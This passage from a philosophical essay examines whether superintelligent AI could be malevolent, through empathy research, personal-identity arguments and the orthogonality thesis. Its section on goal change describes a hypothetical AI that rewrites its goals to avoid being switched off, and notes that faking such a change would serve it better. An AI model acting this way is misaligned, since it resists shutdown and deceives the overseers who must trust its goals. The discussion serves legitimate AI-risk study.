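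So Pearce could agree with Bostrom that an agent can be both skilled at reaching its goals and malevolent. They would still disagree about what would happen if such an agent learned what suffering is like.

### The man in the next bed

Thomas Nagel gives the best-known argument that pain is bad from an impersonal point of view. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures from 1979, he imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel thinks this question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

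Nagel considers three views: that pain isn't bad at all, that it is bad only for the person who has it, and that it is simply bad. He thinks the third is so natural that the burden of proof falls on the other two. If pain were bad only for the person who has it, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be no reason, from any other standpoint, for me to have one. Nagel finds this very peculiar. People want pain to stop because it is bad, not because they have taken up relieving it as a personal project, as they might take up running marathons.

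In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel gives another reason to think that the badness of pain doesn't depend on who feels it. A man in pain could still tell that it was bad even if he lost all idea of himself as one person among others. Nagel concludes that when we think about the man's pain from outside, we should adopt his attitude and judge that the experience ought to stop, whoever is having it.

That doesn't quite follow. A man who wakes up cold needn't think about where he is, but this doesn't mean it is cold everywhere. Likewise, pain might be bad only for the sufferer, even if he isn't thinking about himself.

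George Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, makes a related objection. Even if everyone's pain is equally awful, Nagel still has to show that this gives everyone a reason to want other people's pain to stop. Two boxers may find defeat equally bitter, but neither has a reason to want the other to win. Nagel could reply that defeat is bitter only because boxers want to win, whereas a burn hurts whatever the person wants. This difference is real, but it explains only why pain is bad for everyone who has it, not why it should matter to everyone else.

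Korsgaard describes Nagel's central idea as a conception of oneself as one person among others who are equally real. A sadist can share this conception, and he would be disappointed to learn that his victims weren't real.

Nagel admits that someone can consistently reject his view, though he considers this unreasonable. A sadist who came to accept the view might, like Caligula, remain a sadist.

The same lectures describe what it is like to aim at pain. In the example, a man's friends are badly hurt in a car accident, and he twists a small child's arm so that its grandmother will tell him where her car keys are. The child's cry that it hurts gives him a reason to stop, but he takes it as a sign that he should carry on. If the child weren't in pain, he would twist harder. Nagel says that someone who does this is swimming against the current, and feels acutely that he is doing something awful.

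A man who simply wanted the child to be in pain would pay just as much attention to its pain. He might feel no resistance to causing it, or feel some and enjoy overcoming it. Nagel explains why aiming at pain is horrible for someone who already minds it, but he doesn't show that everyone who pays attention to pain must mind it.

### Knowing what pain is like without feeling it

An intelligent agent can predict a good deal about pain without feeling any. A woman born unable to feel pain can learn that hot stoves make other people scream, and could become an excellent anaesthetist. G Gordon Worley III makes a similar point about machines in a comment on Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), a blog excerpt from the same essay. Worley argues that humans understand others by reusing the mental processes they use to understand themselves, so understanding tends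 to bring empathy. A superintelligence might model other minds differently, and Worley sees no reason to expect empathy if it did.

Another commenter, algekalipso, replies that an unfeeling AI could take over the world, but that its intelligence wouldn't be full-spectrum because it couldn't understand every subjective point of view. That may be true, but if the AI can already predict every reaction to pain, not knowing how pain feels won't make it any less dangerous.

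Even if nobody can fully understand pain without having had some, a person can know what a pain is like without feeling it at the time. A woman who had a terrible toothache last year may remember it well while feeling comfortable. Similarly, a man who was tortured as a prisoner and later tortures prisoners as a guard knows what he is doing to them. His memories might make him recoil, or they might help him choose the methods he found hardest to bear. Pearce's argument requires a tormentor who feels the victim's pain as his own, and knowing what the pain is like isn't enough for that.

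In *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, Aaron White argues that any system that predicts people well has to model their suffering in detail, because suffering affects what they do, and that it would then be incoherent for the system to give suffering no weight in its own decisions. But a fact can matter for prediction without mattering in any other way, and White admits that a gap remains between modelling suffering and caring about it. His argument is also aimed at indifference, whereas a sadist already gives suffering a great deal of weight.

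### What a cruel person has to notice

The German philosopher Max Scheler thought that cruelty depends on understanding. In *The Nature of Sympathy* (1923) he distinguishes grasping what another person feels from sympathizing with him. According to Scheler, a cruel man vividly grasps his victim's pain and enjoys it more as it gets worse. If he couldn't tell that his victim was in pain, he could still injure him, but he would have nothing to enjoy.

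This fits the finding of Chester and his colleagues that sadistic people's pleasure in aggression depended on believing that the victim had suffered. It also fits the ordinary experience that the people who can hurt us most with a remark are usually the ones who know us well.

Pearce could reply that cruelty requires only a partial understanding of suffering. Perhaps a tormentor has to understand something about his victim's pain to enjoy it, but would stop enjoying it if he understood it fully. This is possible, but so far each thing he has learned about the pain has given him more of what he wants, so we would need a reason to expect that learning the rest would have the opposite effect.

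### Helping Elaine, or leaving the room

Psychologists often divide empathy into parts. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* lists the ability to share someone's emotions, the urge to care for his welfare, and the ability to take his perspective. A person can have any of these without the others. A con man can recognize that a widow is lonely without sharing her loneliness or caring about it. A baby that cries because another baby is crying shares its distress but probably doesn't understand whose distress it is. A father whose son is laughing in a feverish delirium cares about him without sharing his good mood.

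Sharing someone's pain can also lead to different desires. One person may be concerned for the victim and want to help, while another may be upset and want to stop seeing the suffering.

Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to separate these motives in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Students watched a young woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks, and could then offer to take her place. If they refused, some would have to keep watching, while others could leave. The psychologists had also told half the students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and the other half that they were very different.

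Among students who thought Elaine was different from them, 64 percent offered to take her place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 18 percent did so when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, the figures were 82 and 91 percent. It seems that many students in the first group mainly wanted to escape, while most in the second wanted Elaine to be all right. Each condition had only eleven students. Both groups saw the same shocks and presumably knew equally well what shocks feel like, so their beliefs about Elaine made the difference in whether they cared.

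If a superintelligence felt everybody's pain but had no concern for anyone, it might switch off the feeling. If it couldn't, it would have a strong reason not to hurt people, but it might still want to. Similarly, a drug that makes alcoholics violently ill if they drink can keep them sober, but often they still want to drink. An agent whose desire for suffering was strong enough might also decide to hurt people even though it would feel their pain.

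The evidence from people with mirror-touch synaesthesia is mixed too. A small early study linked the condition with greater empathy, but Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues found no such link in 2016.

Pearce himself gives a reason to doubt that understanding makes people kind. He thinks that if people could read each other's minds, most relationships would collapse, because so many human thoughts are ill-natured. He blames this on human limitations that a superintelligence wouldn't have. But a superintelligence would also see every ill-natured thought we had about it.

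He also thinks idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than people who hate it. Someone who can't bear how much suffering there is might decide to end it by killing everyone. This person's desire wouldn't be malevolent, because he would want the deaths only as a means, but he would understand suffering very well.

### Aggressive teenagers and psychopathic offenders

Seeing someone in pain activates many of the same brain regions as being in pain. Researchers often treat this activity as a sign that the observer shares the pain, but it is only a rough sign because the same regions are also active in other states.

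Jean Decety, Kalina Michalska and colleagues (2009), in *Atypical empathic responses in adolescents with aggressive conduct disorder*, used it to study teenagers who often hurt others and had conduct disorder, a long-standing pattern of breaking rules and laws that can include bullying, theft and cruelty. The researchers picked the eight teenagers with the most persistent and aggressive histories from a study that had followed about 250 children for nine years. They compared them with eight others of the same age, sex and ethnicity who had never had any symptoms. In the scanner, the teenagers watched short animations in which people hurt their hands or feet by accident or someone else hurt them on purpose.

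Aggressive teenagers' brains responded more strongly to seeing other people's pain, both in regions associated with pain and in the amygdala and ventral striatum. This would be expected if seeing pain upsets them and they lash out because they can't control the feeling, but not if they are less sensitive to other people's pain. Science News' *Bullies’ brains empathize, but with a twist* reported Decety's suggestion that such teenagers may even enjoy seeing others in discomfort, since the amygdala and ventral striatum are tied to reward. But the amygdala is also involved in fear and distress, so the teenagers may have been upset.

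Eight teenagers are too few to settle much. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made in the regions that interested them most, so chance findings are more likely.

Later studies have mostly suggested the opposite. *Association of Callous Traits with Reduced Neural Response to Others' Pain* (Lockwood, Sebastian and colleagues, 2013) found that among children with conduct problems, the more callous ones had weaker brain responses to pictures of people in pain. *Temporoparietal Junction Hypoactivity during Pain-Related Empathy Processing in Adolescents with Conduct Disorder* (Dong, Ming and colleagues, 2017) found that when adolescents watched videos of a needle going into someone's cheek, the 30 with conduct disorder had a weaker response than the 36 without it in a brain region that helps people think about other minds.

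*Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems* combined 23 studies of more than 1,000 young people viewing emotional images. When the images showed people in pain, those with conduct problems had weaker responses in some pain-related regions, such as the thalamus. Their responses didn't differ in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, where the researchers had expected the clearest reduction. The strong responses that Decety and his colleagues found are therefore probably not typical of aggressive teenagers, though they could be real in a few very aggressive ones.

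Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, asked whether psychopathic people can't share others' feelings or just don't. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. The participants first watched clips of hands touching, sometimes painfully, and then watched again with instructions to feel with the people in the clips. Finally, the experimenters touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions responded to the real experience.

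Without instructions to empathize, the offenders had weaker activity than the others in the brain regions that respond to the real experience. Most of this difference disappeared when the experimenters told them to feel with the actors. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a similar pattern in behaviour: people with psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks where they are told to take someone else's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks where they aren't.

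So psychopathic people may be able to share others' pain but seldom make the effort. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation somewhat speculative, because the evidence comes only from brain activity. The results of *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) fit it less well. People with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy responded less in the amygdala and insula even when asked to imagine someone else in pain. Among the most psychopathic, those with more of these traits had more activity in the ventral striatum. This activity might reflect pleasure, but the region also responds to things that are merely interesting.

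Failing to share others' pain spontaneously can't be enough to make someone cruel. *Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014) discusses evidence that some autistic people also share others' feelings more when told to than they do spontaneously, and autistic people aren't generally cruel.

Lockwood's results are some evidence for a modest version of Pearce's view, on which sharing other people's pain tends to restrain us, but they don't show that it would restrain everyone. Meffert's offenders apparently could share other people's pain, and this ability hadn't prevented their crimes. Pearce could say that they weren't using it at the time, so they acted in ignorance. To test this, we would have to find people who do share their victims' pain while hurting them and see whether they stop, which none of these experiments did.

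A defender of the argument from understanding can always say that a person who doesn't stop hasn't fully understood. To test this, we need a way to tell whether he understands that doesn't depend on whether he stops. He might have felt the same pain himself, be able to imagine it vividly, and describe it so well that his victims agree with every word. If he still doesn't fully understand, he must be missing either the fact that the pain is a reason to stop, which Parfit thinks he has overlooked, or the desire to stop it. If full understanding includes that desire, the claim that it brings concern is true only by definition.

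### If the tormentor is his own victim

A different argument is that a tormentor is mistaken about who is suffering, whether or not he understands pain. If there is really no boundary between people, anyone who torments another person torments himself.

Schopenhauer based this conclusion on Kant's view of space and time. He held that we can distinguish two things of the same kind only because they are in different places or exist at different times. But Kant had argued that space and time are ways our minds present the world to us, not features of things in themselves. Schopenhauer inferred that whatever lies behind appearances must be one thing, which he identified as a striving will that appears in every creature. On his view, the tormentor is therefore wrong to think he has no share in the torment, and the victim is wrong to think he has no share in the guilt. A compassionate person has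 some sense of this unity, while a malicious one takes the boundary between himself and others to be absolute.

Even if Kant was right about space and time, Schopenhauer's inference is doubtful, because if we can't count things without space and time, we can't say there is only one thing either. The unity he describes also isn't very peaceful. He pictures the will as sinking its teeth into its own flesh, and this conflict has apparently gone on for as long as animals have existed.

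Arnold Zuboff's *One Self* (1990) gives a modern version that doesn't rely on Kant. Zuboff argues that an experience is mine because of its immediate, first-person character, not because of the particular body or brain that has it. Since every experience has this character for whoever has it, he concludes that every experience is equally mine and that there is only one person, who is everyone. He thinks people don't notice this because the experiences in one body don't include memories of those in another.

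This argument is ingenious, but London and Paris are different places even though each is "here" to the people in it. Similarly, an experience could be mine because it feels immediate *to me*, and we would then need to know who I am before we could say which experiences are mine.

"Closed Individualism" is the ordinary view that each of us is one separate person throughout life. On the Qualia Computing blog, algekalipso argues that a superintelligence wouldn't be deceived by this view, so if it was rational it would aim at the well-being of all sentient creatures.

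That would follow only if the superintelligence already wanted to avoid suffering itself. A sadist could accept Zuboff's view and still want the pain to happen. If he wants as much suffering as possible, no matter whose, then he has learned nothing that affects his plans. If he wants *others* to suffer, his desire can never come true, because on Zuboff's view there aren't any others. But he might easily switch to wanting pain in every body except the one he is now speaking from, and this desire would lead him to do all the same things.

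Suppose a torturer hates to suffer. On Zuboff's view, he can't torture a prisoner without suffering horribly himself, in the prisoner's body. If he accepts this, his desire to torture conflicts with his desire not to suffer, and he may decide to give up torture. But he may also notice that torturing the prisoner feels the same in this body as it always did. He doesn't flinch when the prisoner is struck, and he doesn't remember the prisoner's agony afterwards. He might reasonably conclude that he had only ever wanted to avoid pain in this body, and that he doesn't much mind pain in the prisoner's.

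## The orthogonality thesis applied to malevolent goals

A torturer who discovers that he is his own victim will change his plans only if he already wants something the discovery affects, such as not to suffer himself. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about intelligence in general. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". If intelligence and goals are the perpendicular (orthogonal) axes of a graph, nearly every point on it is a possible agent, including some brilliant agents that want others to suffer.

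Bostrom's examples are agents that want to count grains of sand, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. These agents have no malevolent desires. Such an agent might kill everybody, but only because people were in its way or it could use their atoms. The words "more or less" in the thesis also allow exceptions. Malevolence could be one, so we need to check whether the arguments for the thesis cover it.

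### Bostrom's arguments and exceptions

Bostrom warns against judging which minds are possible by looking at human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical. An artificial mind could differ from both far more than they differed from each other, and it needn't care at all about food, reputation or friends. This removes one reason to expect an intelligent machine to be kind, but also one reason to expect it to be cruel, since people's love of revenge probably evolved too.

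In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are two to the power of a million possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He admits that one could argue this way for any property. The number of possible minds also doesn't help if a malevolent desire is unintelligible, because then no mind could have one, just as no triangle can have four sides.

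Bostrom's main argument is that an agent can search for effective plans to achieve any goal. He then considers the objection that a very intelligent agent might come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and that this belief would change what it wanted. He sees several ways the thesis could survive. Hume may be right that beliefs alone never motivate anybody. If they do, a strong enough desire could still outweigh them, as when a torturer feels that he should stop but has a stronger desire for his victim's pain. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire the belief, or might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. This last possibility is less relevant to malevolence, because a system with nothing like desires could hardly want others to suffer, even if it caused a great deal of suffering.

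Some goals are incompatible with some levels of intelligence. A very stupid agent, for example, may lack the memory for a complicated goal. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for instance by taking twenty years to check each time. Neither exception seems to cover malevolence. A wish that others suffer doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, and although the concept of suffering may be complicated, an agent that wants to prevent suffering needs the same concept.

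Armstrong also argues from human examples. He thinks that if even one person has ever had a certain goal, then people who could build a human-level AI could give it that goal, for example by copying the person's brain. So if a single torturer has wanted a stranger's pain for its own sake, a machine could want it too. Armstrong also describes a purely spiteful "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent. It would carry on after its enemy had died, perhaps by ruining a country its enemy had wanted left alone. He thinks we would only have to exaggerate what vengeful people already do to get such an agent.

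### Possible, easy and likely

People can have three different claims in mind when they say that intelligence and malevolence are compatible:

1. A very intelligent agent with a malevolent desire could exist.
2. It would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent benevolent agent.
3. Such an agent is likely to arise.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. A clockmaker could build a clock that runs backwards, but this doesn't tell us whether it would take longer to build than an ordinary clock. Even if it took no longer, we wouldn't expect to find many in shops, because few people want one. Similarly, to predict the goals of AI systems, we need to know how people will build them and what their builders will be trying to achieve.

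Bostrom asserts only that such agents are possible. He says in a note that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the theoretical possibility and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. According to the weak form, for any goal that an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that its only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal. In his example, aliens pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble thinking of ways to make many paperclips, and according to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could think of those ways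 just as well.

To apply this to cruelty, we can replace the aliens with a kidnapper who will kill your children unless you make your neighbour miserable. You could probably think of several ways to do it, however much you hated it. An agent that wanted the neighbour to be miserable could think of them too, unless wanting this required it to be blind to something and the blindness made it a worse planner. In that case, the strong form would be false for malevolent goals.

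*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses the same two words for a different distinction, which concerns the agent's surroundings.

| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Some possible agent pursues the goal | The agent needs no special complication or defect |
| Miller and colleagues | In some environments, the goal and the level of intelligence are compatible | In every environment, they are compatible |

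If a sadistic AI were as simple to design as a kind one but gave up its goal whenever stronger agents threatened it, Yudkowsky's strong form could be true of sadism, while the strong form in Miller's paper would be false. Miller's could be true and Yudkowsky's would be false if a sadistic AI could keep its goal anywhere, but only with an elaborate mechanism that stopped it thinking about certain subjects.

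Yudkowsky's strong form is close to the claim that a malevolent agent would be no harder to build, but not quite the same, because a design can be simple and still be hard to find with the methods engineers use. We can't infer from either pair of theses which goals are likely.

### Turning a kind planner around

The best argument that intelligence can serve cruelty as well as kindness is that both require the same knowledge. Suppose a planner is comparing three ways to run a prison, and predicts that they will cause 2, 5 and 9 units of suffering. It will choose the first plan if it wants to minimize suffering and the third if it wants to maximize it. Either way, it has to know how prisoners react to cold, hunger and solitude, and it makes the same three predictions.

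We can make the kind planner sadistic just by replacing "choose the lowest number" with "choose the highest". Its understanding of prisons doesn't have to change. If we gave the sadistic version a better theory of human psychology, it could use the theory just as the kind one could.

Armstrong gives a related argument about an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. A man of ordinary intelligence who wants others to suffer could ask it what each of his plans would lead to, then choose the one that would cause the most suffering. Together, the man and the oracle would plan as well as a superintelligence with his goal. So anyone who denies that a malevolent superintelligence could exist has to say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would stop working when a malevolent person used it.

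The reversal argument works only if we can change an agent's goal without changing the machinery that makes its predictions. Some designs allow this, such as a textbook "utility maximizer", in which one part of the program scores each outcome and another looks for the plan with the highest score. But human brains and neural networks, as Armstrong notes, don't have a clear scoring part, so there may be no single instruction to reverse. In his argument about empathy, Pearce also denies that goals and predictions can be separated, since he thinks a mind couldn't fully grasp suffering without caring about it.

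Even when the parts are separable, a planner's knowledge may reflect the goals it has pursued. A kind planner needs to find the mildest plan, so it may never have worked out whether the worst plan would cause 9 units of suffering or 90. It will also have had more practice at coming up with mild plans. A nurse who turned cruel would know a lot about pain, but might be a clumsy torturer at first. This handicap would be temporary for an agent that could learn.

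Armstrong tries to do without the assumption. A man with a gun to his head will work hard for almost any goal, and the gun doesn't make him less intelligent. We could build a similar arrangement into one machine. A clever part wants only to survive, while a simple part measures some quantity and threatens to erase the clever part if the quantity is too low. If that quantity is suffering, the machine as a whole will use its intelligence to cause suffering.

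This machine would behave like a malevolent superintelligence, but it would probably not want anyone to suffer for its own sake. The part that understands suffering only wants to survive, and the part that insists on suffering may be no more capable of wanting things than a thermostat. Armstrong suggests that if the clever part were at all like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That may be right, but it relies on a fact about human psychology that might not hold for other minds.

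The argument also doesn't show that malevolence and benevolence are equally easy to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells Yudkowsky's story about an AI that has to maximize human happiness. It measures happiness by counting smiles, so it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. If we reversed its goal, it might fill the universe with tiny frowning faces, which wouldn't suffer. So a builder who wanted to produce suffering would have to define it accurately, just like one who wanted to prevent it.

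In another way, malevolence may be easier to build into an agent than benevolence. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. A purely malevolent goal can be simpler than a benevolent one. An agent that wanted only to minimize suffering might kill everyone painlessly, so a truly benevolent agent also has to care about people's lives, their freedom and much else, while a malevolent agent could care only about causing suffering.

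### Why a sadist would refuse to become kind

An intelligent sadist probably wouldn't choose better goals, even if it could change its own. Yudkowsky explains why with an example. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he can foresee that he will kill them if he takes the pill, so he refuses it.

Now suppose someone offers a sadist a pill that will make him kind. He expects to cause 900 days of agony if he refuses it and none if he takes it. He refuses because he wants people to suffer. Gandhi might beg him to take the pill, but the two would agree about its effects. The sadist would be glad afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take it now, just as Gandhi has no reason to take a pill that would make him glad to be a murderer.

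An agent judges a possible change to its goal by the goal it currently has. A more intelligent agent can better predict the effects of such a change, so it should also be better at avoiding changes that would hinder its current goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) reports an objection from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, realize that preserving ecosystems was more worthwhile, and do that instead. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, because it would have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. By this reasoning, a torturer who would stop as soon as he found a worthier aim wants suffering only conditionally. But Häggström concedes that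 his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that agents can have fixed final goals, which is part of what the objection questions.

An agent may also want to keep a goal but be unable to. People's values drift as they grow older, often without their noticing. Yudkowsky points out that researchers have written down formulas for agents that can reflect on themselves and still keep their goals, whatever those goals are. But as of early 2017, the latest of these agents needed computing time that was roughly an exponential of an exponential, so nobody could have run one on a large problem.

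He also reports a doubt raised by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who gives some probability to the view that powerful AI systems could keep only certain goals when they reflect, perhaps because only goals about their own sensory inputs are easy enough to check. Many kind goals would then be unstable, but so would the desire that others suffer, since it is about other minds, not the agent's inputs. An agent that cared only about its inputs might love the sound of screams, but a recording would satisfy it as well as real suffering would.

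Some agents have goals about their own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. A sadist who was ashamed of his cruelty might have this desire, and if it was strong enough he would take the pill. Bostrom adds that an agent might delete part of a goal if the benefit of keeping it didn't justify the storage it used. A sadist who was certain never to meet another creature could give up his sadism for this reason.

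### When changing a goal serves the goal

Other agents can give a sadist a better reason to change. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and realizes its programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was out of danger. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier to read so they can see the change is real. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

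A change like this makes sense when the agent expects it to serve its old goal better, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. Successfully pretending to change would serve the old goal even better, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

A sadistic AI would find such a bargain harder to strike. The programmers may tolerate an AI that devotes half its efforts to making paperclips, since they don't mind paperclips, but they would hardly tolerate one that spent that effort making people suffer. The sadist might have to give up its desire altogether, and it would do that only if it expected more suffering as a result.

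Häggström imagines a powerful AI that cares about ecosystems and gives a paperclip maximizer an ultimatum. If the maximizer adopts the ecosystem goal, the powerful AI will build and maintain a mountain of paperclips, and if not, it will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds. The maximizer agrees, because this leads to more paperclips. A kind AI couldn't make a sadist an equivalent offer, because it would have to create vast suffering, but an AI indifferent to suffering could.

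In another example from Miller's paper, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet hostile agents rewrites itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which is what it originally wanted. Similarly, a sadist that expected to meet spiteful enemies might turn itself into a kind agent that hated to see anyone in pain. Its enemies would then torture people to upset it, causing the suffering it had originally wanted but now found horrifying.

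Agents can also lose their original goals without planning to. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that ends up hating paperclips after two changes, each of which it accepts willingly. The same could happen to a sadist. Suppose the sadist allies with an agent that wants only thumbtacks, and to build trust, both adopt the goal of maximizing suffering and thumbtacks, weighted equally. They then meet a third agent, which loves thumbtacks, hates suffering, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

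Suppose they expect a war to leave the world with 10 units of suffering and 10 units of thumbtacks, and giving in to leave it with no suffering and 50 units of thumbtacks. By their shared goal, war is worth half of 10 plus half of 10, which is 10, and giving in is worth half of 0 plus half of 50, which is 25. So they give in, and the former sadist now hates suffering. By its original goal, this is much worse than war, since the world contains no suffering instead of 10 units.

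The sadist could have prevented this by building in a rule against any later change that was worse when judged by its original goal, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

How much an agent has to compromise on its goals depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues say that the full orthogonality thesis applies to an agent far more powerful than all others, since it doesn't need to please them. An agent with a few strong rivals will probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally matched agents compete for the means of survival and can't agree to limit the competition, each may have to give up almost everything it cares about except influencing the others. Since an agent's intelligence affects which changes it makes, they count these cases against their strong form of the thesis but not the weak one. Such pressures affect how likely malevolent agents are to arise and last, but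 not whether they could exist.

This pressure rewards agents for carrying out their threats as well as for keeping their promises, so it doesn't always favour kindness. The paper quotes Stephen Omohundro, who suggested that an agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, so that others wouldn't dare attack it. In Robert Frank's argument about deterrence, evolution could give a herder such a desire, but Omohundro's agent would choose to have it. Competition might therefore rid a general sadist of its sadism but also give an ordinary paperclip maximizer a desire for revenge.

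### Whether reflection would change its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for the danger of superintelligent AI confuses two kinds of intelligence. They accept that instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal, can be combined with any goal. But they think a machine beyond human control would need general intelligence like ours, which lets people reflect on their goals. Even someone whose parents had taught her to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to live, and Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from doing the same.

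Häggström agrees that an intelligent agent could reflect on its goals, though he thinks its design might affect how often it does. But he argues that it would need a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another, and that it would use the goal it already has. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that an AI that wants only to win at Go should be able to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, but not that killing all humans is bad. Häggström replies that the AI can consider both thoughts, but that considering a thought is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, even though it can consider the idea.

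Whether the AI accepts that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means that the AI will win fewer games, the claim may be false. If it means that the world will contain less pleasure and more suffering, the AI can agree and keep playing Go. A sadist could also agree that torture is bad in this second sense and be glad that it causes suffering.

This reply works well for an agent with a single clear goal. Most people have many vague goals, and can use some to criticize the rest. Häggström suggests that our flexibility may come from confusion about what we want rather than from superior intelligence. He may be right, but an AI could be confused in the same way. If it were partly cruel and partly kind, reflection might make it kinder, or might lead it to discard the pity that conflicts with its cruelty.

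Müller and Cannon give a reason to think that an intelligent agent might change its goals, which matters for how likely malevolent agents are. But to show that a malevolent agent with general intelligence couldn't exist, they would have to show that reflection always changes malevolent goals, and it doesn't follow from people sometimes changing their goals that it always does.

### Whether it would discover that cruelty is wrong

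If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, a superintelligence might discover that cruelty is wrong and stop being cruel. Häggström points out that this argument needs three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". A philosopher can accept the first premise without the other two. Parfit's view of reasons, for example, does not support the third.

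Defenders of the second premise can use Parfit's comparison with mathematics. An AI that could take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, so perhaps it would learn moral truths in the same way. But a mistake in calculus may make a sadist's torture chamber collapse, whereas failing to notice that cruelty is wrong won't make any of his plans fail. To predict what other people will do, he needs to know what they think is wrong, but he can know this without agreeing with them.

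Yudkowsky calls the third premise "universalist moral internalism". He imagines a paperclip maximizer that can very accurately predict everything people will say and think about morality, but isn't moved by any of it. It could be clever enough to enclose stars and collect their energy, and it would be just as powerful if we denied that it truly understands morality or is really intelligent.

Häggström admits that if all three premises are true, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. Moral knowledge would override a sadist's present goal, so that goal would no longer determine which goal the sadist kept. The argument would then count even against the claim that a very intelligent malevolent agent could exist. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because it concerns only skill at planning. Häggström doubts that all three premises are true, but thinks we should give the possibility some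 weight.

It would also matter what the moral truths were. If wrongdoers really deserve to suffer, a superintelligence that followed the moral truth would want the guilty to suffer. Häggström recalls a more alarming possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the moral truth is that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might want us dead, but only as a means of replacing us with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

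Häggström credits Armstrong with pointing out that there are possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. An agent's goals may change as it reflects and then become stable. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goals are possible, while the Tall Order allows only one set. But there may be several possible sets, some of them malevolent. We could then reject the orthogonality thesis and still have to worry about an intelligent sadist.

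### Goals that change along with beliefs

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that much of what we call an agent's values tends to change as the agent gets more intelligent, but she doesn't think that all goals converge. The title compares this relationship between values and intelligence to that of two lines that are neither parallel nor at right angles. She rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and has doubts about his weak form.

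One of her arguments concerns the limits on what agents can compute. Decision theorists describe a perfectly rational agent as having precise probabilities and consistent preferences, and as choosing whatever has the highest expected value. In a complex world, this takes far more computation than any real agent can manage. So more intelligent agents will usually have tidier desires. If so, the form of an agent's desires isn't independent of its intelligence. But the desire to hurt others can be messy or tidy, so a stupid sadist might hurt whoever annoys him that day, while a clever one might have a consistent policy.

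Another argument is that learning about the world can change the concepts an agent thinks with. Someone who wanted to damn his enemy's soul would have to decide what to want if he stopped believing in souls. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate old goals into a new picture of the world, and that a mind much more intelligent than ours might find paperclips an unnatural thing to care about. The concept of suffering may survive such changes better than the concept of a paperclip. If pain is a real feature of the world, as Pearce thinks, even a very alien scientist would have a use for the concept.

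She also argues that intelligent agents notice similarities between the things they care about, and adjust their values to treat like cases alike. For example, people who have thought about computer copies of human minds are more likely to accept that the copies would be conscious. Noticing this similarity may lead a kind person to care about the copies too, but a sadist might only conclude that he had more potential victims.

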